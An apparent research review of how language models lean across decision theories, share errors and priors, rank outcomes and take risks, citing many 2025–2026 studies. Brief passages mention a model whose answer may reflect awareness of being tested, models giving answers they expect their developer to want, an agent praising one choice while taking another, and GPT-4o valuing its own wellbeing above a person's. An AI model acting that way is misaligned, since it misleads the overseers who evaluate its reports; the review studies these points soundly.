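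Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these problems. Anthropic ran recent Claude models on DTBench, reproduced the correlation, and then varied how much computation each model used to reason before answering. With more computation, the models understood the decision theories better and also agreed with EDT more often. A model's training is the same at every setting, so differences in training between models can't explain this result. The benchmark's makers tried a similar check on the most recent models, but the results were too noisy to interpret because extra reasoning hardly improved those models' capability scores.

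*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, missing about eight of 407, which leaves little room for improvement. Any measured difference in capability among the best models now depends on a handful of questions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether the trend continues in more capable models.

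### Whether EDT is the right name for the attitude

A model that rejects CDT's answers does not necessarily accept EDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer as EDT to nearly all of the attitude questions, so the correlation fits either theory about equally well. The smoking lesion problem could distinguish them, but many defenders of EDT deny that EDT recommends abstaining in realistic versions, so the benchmark includes very few problems of that kind. The few questions that distinguish the theories include XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

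Anthropic looked for the difference in Mythos 5's written reasoning. At the maximum effort setting, the model mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. In 102 answers, it worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer and CDT a different one, and it always chose the answer FDT and EDT shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of them.

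| Theory | Answers it fits when EDT and FDT agree (90) | Answers it fits when CDT and FDT agree (12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | 10 | 10 of 102 |
| EDT | 90 | at most 2 | at most 92 of 102 |
| FDT | 90 | 10 | 100 of 102 |

FDT fits the answers best, but its whole advantage over EDT comes from 12 of them. The model also determined what FDT recommends itself, since no expert has labelled the questions for that theory. If it tended to label its preferred answer as FDT's recommendation, the table would look much the same.

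Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a problem and know the published answer, as Mythos 5 did with XOR blackmail. It correctly worked out that EDT recommends paying, dismissed this as "managing the news", and concluded that the agent should refuse. But it also named the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they argue for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. A model that agrees with FDT could give this answer, but so could one that is trying to match the literature. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its choice.

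An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits FDT less neatly. The comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* break down the 17 unconfounded questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT and EDT recommend the same answer to 13 of these, so the model departed from both. In one of the 13, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although EDT and FDT both favour smoking there. FDT and ordinary EDT give different answers to only three questions, and to one of those only because it refers to EDT by name. The remaining question was unclear. These disagreements with EDT therefore look mostly like mistakes or leftover sympathy for CDT, with little sign of a consistent third theory.

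Models usually name FDT or an updateless theory when asked directly which decision theory they prefer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 answers out of 100. However, naming a theory is much easier than applying it consistently.

### Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and the smoking lesion

People have informally surveyed models by posing the classic problems in ordinary conversation. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all nine models surveyed, from seven developers, favoured taking one box. A Mistral model first said it had no beliefs or preferences, then chose one box when told it had to pick.

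A small survey in early 2026 asked seven newer models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the second problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, and if it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. The question is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" answer one half because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new, while "thirders" answer one third because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

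All seven models were one-boxers in Newcomb's problem and thirders in Sleeping Beauty. Three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max), and the other four were Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models tended to be more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem, but their stated confidences changed between runs and with small changes in wording. Some coaxing could bring Claude to a version of the halfer position, at 55% confidence.

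The survey then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, one dollar more than the transparent box held. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. The others that answered still took one box, but Qwen declined this time to give a personal answer.

A model with a principled reason for one-boxing may still switch when the size of the prize changes, although the survey interprets switching as a sign that the model has no such principle. EDT's recommendation, for example, depends on the prize. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,001 × p under EDT, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × p + $2,001 × (1 − p). For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, and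 FDT's calculation gives the same result.

DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes, as a consistent EDT agent would. Grok got about the same two figures but still took one box, which neither EDT nor FDT supports on those figures. A model that had learned the famous answer without the reasons for it would respond this way. Claude took one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is right if the predictor is nearly perfect. It added that one-boxing had appealed partly because the original prize was large, and that this feeling was probably a mistake.

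The survey also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen again objected to the word "personal", and the other six models chose to smoke, five of them with high confidence. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, and some of the models mentioned FDT by name. Sophisticated versions of EDT recommend the same choices, so the result counts only against CDT and the simplest version of EDT. The smoking questions came in the same conversations as the earlier ones, so a model that had just defended one-boxing may have tried to stay consistent.

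Both surveys relied on very few conversations and recorded what models endorse, which might not predict their behaviour even if the reports are sincere. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that an agent facing a predictor who can be fooled has a reason to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. In the author's pilot tests, cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma was also less popular than one-boxing, although the two problems have much the same structure.

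### Choices in games against similar agents

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic experiment, in which nine models played a prisoner's dilemma instead of giving opinions about one. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points and told that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X anywhere from 0 to 100.

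Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting at every level of similarity. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as you with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating when s is above 50%.

Six of the nine models followed roughly the same pattern, always defecting at 0% similarity, always cooperating at 100%, and completing the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher similarity. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random at every level.

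GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about the same to run, yet one acted like a causal decision theorist and the other like an evidential one. Cost is only a rough guide to capability, but the difference makes it unlikely that capability alone determines how a model plays. Claude Haiku's record also suggests that the tight correlation among Anthropic's models may not carry over to their choices.

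Wording had a large effect on some models. When the prompt gave the agents' percentage difference instead of their percentage similarity, Gemma 4 cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. But the models that cooperated did so at lower similarity when mutual cooperation earned more points, as the calculation predicts. If it earns each agent 5 points, the predicted threshold falls from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

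Few of the models appeared to cooperate out of concern for the other player. Kundu and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the models' written reasoning, and it found that they nearly always appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the total for both players. As the similarity between players rose, the models argued more often that agents who reason alike will reach the same decision, in up to 96% of cases. These models have the same goal as CDT agents but differ from them in what they take their own choice to imply about the other player's.

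### Training text, imitation and deference

Several features of training could produce the trend towards EDT even if better reasoning played no part. The most obvious is the training text. In a 2020 survey cited in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% towards two-boxing. Among specialists in decision theory, the figures were 20% and 73%. But in a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, 63% of users favoured one-boxing and 7% favoured two-boxing. A commenter on the article observed that GPT-4o's answers matched the forum's consensus and were clearer than most of what the forum's users had written.

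Models that learned mostly from philosophers should lean the other way, so training text can explain the trend only if LessWrong and writing influenced by it have a strong effect on the models. Some users of the forum suspect that Anthropic trains on more of this text than other companies do, which would help explain the 0.97, but nobody outside the company can check. Training text could also explain part of the effect of extra computation, because a model that reasons for longer has more chance to recall text from its training, as Mythos 5 did with XOR blackmail.

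Models from different companies might agree because companies copy each other's methods, and some train their models on the output of other companies' models. A slight lean in one popular model could spread to many this way. Unanimity among seven or nine models would then be much less impressive than it looks, because the models wouldn't be independent. Imitation doesn't explain where the lean came from, though, or why it grew from one Claude model to the next.

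Deference to experts seems to work in the opposite direction. In an informal test, telling models to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position changed many of their answers, even for the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the ordinary wording and one box after this instruction. Its first answer conflicts with the impression that all recent models one-box, and the change suggests that some models give CDT's answer because they expect it to be the respectable one. Claude models may also give the answer they expect Anthropic to want, which this instruction doesn't test.

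Some researchers think the most likely cause is training in which several AI agents work together, since most such training is cooperative. If agents that treat their choices as linked do better at shared tasks, training might favour that way of thinking. But reinforcement learning arguably favours CDT, because many of its algorithms select for actions that cause the system to get a high reward. The effect also depends on what the agents do together. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 moved towards CDT when trained on games against copies of itself. Multi-agent training could therefore push attitudes either way, and developers don't publish enough about it to show which effect is stronger.

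If none of the companies set out to train models that favour EDT, the trend is a side effect of training them for other things, and it might not persist if the training changed.

### A fixed bias that better models apply more accurately

The correlation between capability and agreement with EDT might also arise without any change in attitude. Suppose every model is equally inclined to choose whatever EDT recommends, but weak models often can't work out what that is. When a model can't work it out, it picks one of two answers at random. A model that succeeds 20% of the time then agrees with EDT on 20% + 40% = 60% of questions, while one that succeeds 96% of the time agrees on 96% + 2% = 98%.

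More reasoning seems to have made Gemini apply the same rule more exactly in the prisoner's dilemma. With a low setting for reasoning effort, it shifted from defection to cooperation over several levels of similarity, while with a high setting it switched sharply at about 50%, where the expected payoffs are equal. Anthropic's finding about extra computation is ambiguous for the same reason. The models that agreed more with EDT after longer reasoning had also become better at working out what EDT recommends, so the extra reasoning may have made them favour EDT more or only apply it more accurately.

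The makers of DTBench tested this explanation statistically. Many of their scenarios include questions about both what EDT or CDT would do and what the model itself would do, so each model has a local capability score for each of these scenarios as well as a global score for the whole benchmark. If better models merely apply a fixed bias more accurately, models with the same local score on a scenario should lean towards EDT there to the same extent, whatever their global scores.

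They used both scores in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a model would give EDT's answer. The global score still helped to predict the answer after they accounted for the local score. This is evidence that more capable models have a stronger preference for EDT.

The evidence would be stronger if the local scores were more reliable. Each scenario has only a few capability questions, and a model can get those right by luck. Suppose two models both answer the local questions correctly, but one scores 50% on the whole benchmark and the other 95%. The second is much more likely to have understood the scenario, so the global score would be informative even if the two models had the same bias. More capability questions per scenario would reduce this problem.

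The remaining explanation is that better reasoning leads models to reject CDT because the arguments against it are good. One difficulty is that specialists in decision theory understand the theories very well and mostly take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Another is that DTBench's capability questions test whether a model can apply a theory, and a model might do that perfectly without being good at judging which theory is right.

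Cooper and colleagues measure something closer to that second ability by having models rate arguments on decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, and comparing their ratings with experts'. The best models still score well below the estimated ceiling on this test, but close to it on DTBench. The two explanations therefore predict different trends. If models have a fixed bias, their agreement with EDT should level off, because they already work out the theory's recommendation almost every time. If better judgement is changing their attitudes, those attitudes may keep shifting as models get better at evaluating arguments, and could shift towards FDT or even back towards CDT.

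## Comparisons across models: beliefs, errors and values

A language model's choices depend on its prior and its values, as well as on the decision theory it leans towards. Researchers have compared priors and values across weaker and stronger models. The most useful evidence about beliefs comes from questions that models get wrong.

### Why a shared error can reveal a shared prior

If two students both write that Paris is the capital of France, they may have nothing in common except knowing the answer. If both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, knowing the answer can't explain why they agree. They probably made the same assumption, for example that a country's best-known city is its capital.

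The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose two models don't know the answer to a question and choose among three wrong answers according to how plausible each seemed beforehand. If both choose these answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they will match 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. If the second model has these probabilities in reverse order, they will match 18% of the time. If both models give all three answers equal probability, they will match a third of the time.

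Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of agreement on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |

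Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. By the study's estimates for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both err. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. The corresponding rise on the Hugging Face leaderboard is smaller, from 40% to 45%. If the two models come from the same company, the rate is higher by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face.

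Later work supports the trend. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity rises with capability and that no single subject accounts for the rise. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 higher among leading GPT, Claude and Grok models than among models with downloadable weights. It was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

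However, shared errors don't always come from shared priors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, and two models give the same wrong answer by chance on a third of the other questions they both miss. Two strong models that both miss 20 other questions will agree on about 37 of 50 apparent errors, or 73%. Two weak models that both miss 300 others will agree on at most 130 of 330, or 39%. The strong pair looks more alike even though neither pair shares any assumptions. Questions that would mislead any reasoner have the same effect, because they make up a larger share of a strong model's mistakes.

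*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Bad reference answers probably aren't the main cause, because an audit flagged 5.5% of them as possibly wrong, and removing those changed the average shared error by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

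Comparing models with people helps to show whether the models' shared errors come from misleading questions or from assumptions peculiar to models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Unexpected events make most sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, but that raises the correlation among people too. The difference may be partly because individual people are less consistent, which lowers the correlation between them. The comparison is still good evidence that these three models share assumptions, but it can't show whether weaker models share fewer.

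### Answers to open-ended requests

A request for a metaphor has no single correct answer, so knowing the right answer can't explain why models agree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models' answers to such requests are strikingly alike. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the metaphors reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

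In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons. In answers from 43 models, supplied by the original researchers, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the preference for rivers was real. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

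A larger problem is that the original study judged similarity by comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs already passed the original study's main similarity threshold. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

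The original study did not compare models with people, who may also like to describe time as a river. Research summarised in *The One-Word Census* (2026) fills part of this gap. Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on creativity tests resemble one another far more than people's answers do. Another team found that larger models often give less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. But this trend concerns variety within a single model, and two models could each become more repetitive while favouring different answers.

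### Priors elicited from language models

Psychologists can measure a prior more directly with iterated learning. A participant sees some data and guesses what produced it. The experimenter generates new data from that guess, shows it to the participant, and repeats the process many times. If the participant's guesses follow Bayes' rule, the frequency of each guess eventually matches its prior probability, whatever the first data were. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4, using 100 separate chains of guesses in each experiment.

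Suppose a model must guess whether a ball came from an urn that is 90% red or one that is 10% red, and its prior for the mostly red urn is 80%. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 97% after a red ball and falls to 31% after a blue one. Each new ball comes from the urn the model just guessed. If the model guesses each urn with the probability it assigns to that urn, it will guess the mostly red urn 80% of the time in the long run, so researchers can estimate its prior from its guesses.

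The method fails if the model always names the more probable urn. It would then say "mostly red" after every red ball and "mostly blue" after every blue one, naming each urn half the time, and an experimenter would conclude that the prior was 50%. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) raises this problem because language models sometimes choose deterministically, while the method assumes that they sample. *AutoElicit* (2024) also raises the question of whether a model uses the prior it states when it makes predictions from examples.

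An experiment on GPT-4 alone can't show whether priors become more alike as models improve. Researchers would need to run the same chains on weaker and stronger models, after checking how each model turns its probabilities into guesses. For now, most of the evidence of a trend in models' assumptions comes from the errors they share.

### Utility Engineering

The most extensive evidence that capable models share values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B".

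Each pair appeared in both orders, usually ten times. Models with no clear preference often pick the same letter whichever event it stands for, and averaging the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split. The researchers then fitted a utility to each event, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The fitted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

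where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit to choices left out of the calculation indicates that one ranking can summarise the model's answers.

The fitted utilities matched models' preferences more closely as the models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

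Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They compared models in pairs, treating each model's utilities as a list of numbers. Among models with similar test scores, the spread of utilities fell as scores rose. They suspect that the cause is training on overlapping text.

Some of this apparent convergence may come from better measurement. Suppose the underlying values of any two models have a correlation of 0.9, whatever the models' size. If small models answer so erratically that their measured utilities have a correlation of only 0.5 with their underlying ones, the measured utilities of two small models will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23. If large models' measured utilities have a correlation of 0.95 with their underlying ones, the result for two large models will be about 0.81, even though their underlying values are no more alike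 than those of the small models. Weaker models' mistakes raised the same doubt about the trend towards evidential decision theory.

Models can also agree easily on this list of events, because any model that understands the descriptions will probably rank an asteroid disaster below a kayak. Such comparisons reveal little about how a model trades one good thing against another.

### Exchange rates between lives

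Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives from one group had the same utility to a model as one life from another. They fitted the utility of saving N people from a group with the curve a ln N + b, where a and b can differ between groups. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

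These ratios are very sensitive to small changes in the fitted utilities. In the simplest case, one Japanese life has the same utility as e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US) American lives. If a is 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a ratio of ten to one and a gap of 0.5 gives about 1.6 to one, although the two countries rank in the same order in both cases.

GPT-4o's trade-offs between the lives of different groups changed when a critic reran an experiment with a reworded question. The original question asked which of two statements about people being saved the model preferred, without saying that the people in the other statement would die. With that consequence spelled out, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives equal to one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The reply was that the original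 question deliberately compared two pieces of news, so the new wording described different situations. The reply also conceded that models have no single utility function, and that letting them reason before answering brings the ratios much closer to one.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the prompt in other ways, including translating it into other languages, relabelling the options and placing unrelated software logs before the question. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a more meaningful change, the task a model is doing when it chooses. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

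The overall rankings barely changed across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9. The correlation can be high despite such differences because it depends largely on obvious comparisons, such as nuclear war against a gift of money.

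Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with exchange rates typically varying by a factor of 3.68. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with a factor of 1.69. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result counts against the idea that more capable models settle on one fixed set of weights. Greater capability may instead make a model better at guessing what each kind of writing calls for.

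In a second test, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherence but questioned its importance. They fitted rankings to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

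Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was told to try hard, the judges preferred its text 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better, but didn't for outcomes they had said they preferred. A fitted utility summarises a model's answers to one kind of question, and may not be a final goal that guides the model's other behaviour.

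### Divergence when two values conflict

Choices between two legitimate values test more directly how a model weighs them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model must choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

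Twelve leading models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and rewrote many of them to push models towards one side, so these counts don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The pattern of disagreement is more informative. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Other values, such as business effectiveness, varied between individual models but not clearly between companies, and some models expressed such a value 4.5 times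 as often as others.

Much of the disagreement arose where developers' written rules give no clear answer. OpenAI publishes detailed rules, so Zhang and colleagues could check its models' answers against those rules. All five OpenAI models broke the rules on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. In some cases two rules conflicted, so almost any answer would break one of them.

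This evidence is compatible with the convergence in *Utility Engineering*. Twelve models could all rank honesty and helpfulness above cruelty and still differ in how much honesty they would give up for helpfulness. The stress test didn't measure whether weaker models disagree more, so it can't rule out slow convergence. But all twelve models were among the most capable of their time, and they still weighed values differently.

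### Shared training

If models do become more similar as they become more capable, this may be because they are discovering what any good reasoner would believe or value. But overlaps in training could also explain it, just as they might explain the models' common lean towards evidential decision theory. An audit cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026) links similarity between model families to shared training text, shared methods for turning a text predictor into an assistant, and training on other models' answers.

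Two models on the leaderboards may have an undisclosed connection. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no public information linking the two models, but models developed independently would be very unlikely to match so closely. Outsiders can't correct for such connections when companies don't disclose them.

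Choosing models from different families reduces shared error but does not eliminate it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to predict which statements each would treat as true. The resulting errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The correlation across families could come from capability, but it could also come from training data, because different families learn from much of the same text.

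Shared training text can even explain why models become more similar as they become more capable, because a better predictor matches the patterns in its training text more closely. Two perfect predictors of the same text would make identical predictions, which would reflect any false assumptions or moral attitudes in that text. Greater capability would then make models converge, but only on what the text contains. Models trained on different text could become less similar as they improved.

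For this reason, similarity among existing models is weak evidence about capable agents in general. Suppose the observed similarity has a 90% probability if capability itself makes agents alike, and an 80% probability if shared training does. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so even odds between the two explanations would move to about 53% against 47%. More models with the same training history would add little evidence. In a 2026 result that Gorbett and colleagues cite, nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

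Similarities inside the models are ambiguous in the same way. According to one hypothesis, larger models come to represent the world in a common way because they are all learning about the same reality. If so, they should be most alike on problems they solve, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a higher similarity score on problems the models failed (0.897) than on those they solved (0.830). Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, so much of the measured similarity comes from the networks' design. The result also depends on the level of detail. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agree strongly in how they arrange sentences overall but less in which sentences they place close together.

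Greater capability might also make models' values more alike by improving their moral reasoning. If so, models that are better at other kinds of reasoning should usually be better at moral reasoning too. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tested this with 1,000 moral dilemmas and over 23,000 marking criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about the dilemmas. Models also favoured certain ethical theories, including Kant's and Bentham's, possibly as a side effect of training.

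### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out whether capability itself makes models alike, researchers would have to vary capability and training separately. They could divide a large body of text into two parts that express different assumptions and values, exclude other models' answers from both, and train small, medium and large models on each part. They would then use two different methods of later training on separate copies of each model. The results would differ depending on what makes models alike.

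| Main cause of similarity | Larger models trained on the same text | Larger models trained on different text |
|---|---|---|
| Capability itself | More alike | More alike |
| Shared text | More alike | No more alike, and perhaps less |
| Shared methods of later training | Alike only if the later training matches | Alike only if the later training matches |

Each version would also need several training runs that differ only in their random starting point, to show how much models differ by chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses such runs to study when models become more alike and when they diverge. Researchers would also have to ask every question repeatedly and correct for inconsistent answers, or small models would again look more different than they are.

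Cheaper experiments could answer parts of the question. Researchers could take several copies of one partly trained model and train each differently from then on, to measure how much the later training contributes. They could also compare a single model's priors or utilities at successive points in training to see whether they change as its abilities grow, although the model also sees more of the text as training continues.

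If people wrote all the training text, even the full experiment would not test whether large models agree because of what human societies have in common. Separate societies share many needs and experiences, which might lead models trained on their writings to agree about pain or friendship. Researchers could test this by training some models on artificial worlds whose inhabitants have different needs, but those models would have to become capable enough for the comparison to be useful.

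## Choice experiments: risk, long shots and threats

Two agents that agree on how valuable each outcome is may still take different risks to get what they value. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes step-by-step instructions for risky choices. The model estimates how likely an event is, calculates the expected value of each option, and picks the option with the higher value. In one example, it can pay a fixed 50 or accept a 20% chance of losing 300. Accepting the risk loses 60 on average, so under these instructions the model should pay the 50.

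The estimate and the arithmetic have correct answers, and a more capable model should get them right more often. The last step depends on attitude to risk. Somebody who knew both figures might still take the gamble for its 80% chance of losing nothing, and that would not be a mistake. When a language model departs from expected value, it can be hard to tell whether it miscalculated or has a different attitude to risk.

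### Reasoning models and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between gambles. They used three basic pairs of gambles and a version of each with the gains turned into losses.

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
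| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to work out the odds. The researchers also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. These variations produced 324 questions, which each model answered ten times. For comparison, 360 people in the United States chose between the same gambles.

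The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5, and these models often changed their choices when the options were reordered or the same numbers appeared as losses instead of gains. Neither group behaved much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

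Seeing lists of past payoffs moved every leading model's choices away from expected value, moderately for the reasoning models and dramatically for the conversational ones. People's choices, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw past payoffs. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain.

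The split follows the type of training more closely than general capability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, belongs with the reasoning models, while the ordinary conversational version does not. The two versions of Qwen3-30B differ in the same way, as do those of Olmo-3-7B. GPT-4.1 is more capable than any of these small models at most tasks, but it belongs with the conversational models. Olmo's developers built the conversational version from an early stage of the reasoning version, so further training seems to have moved the model away from expected value.

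Larger open models still generally chose more like an expected-value maximizer, and more like people, than smaller ones did. The small reasoning models also lost much of their advantage when they had to infer the odds from past payoffs, which tests prediction as well as choice.

The reasoning models' choices match expected value, but the experiment reveals little about their attitude to risk. Suppose an agent values a payoff of x at xˢ, so that s = 1 means indifference to risk and a lower s means caution about gains. Any s between about 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the same choices as s = 1 in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a similar formula that also allowed for distorted probabilities. Their best estimate of s for GPT-5.1 was 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, was entirely above 1.

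Agents in that range can disagree sharply about long shots. If each can exchange 1 unit for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10²⁵ units, an agent with s = 1 values the chance at 100,000 and accepts, while an agent with s = 0.75 values it at about 0.06 and refuses.

### A slot machine that loses money

The three pairs of gambles were single choices. A model that acts on its own may face the same risk many times, and its earlier wins and losses may influence its later choices. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play 19,200 games on a simulated slot machine. A model started with $100 and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average and stopping immediately had the highest expected value.

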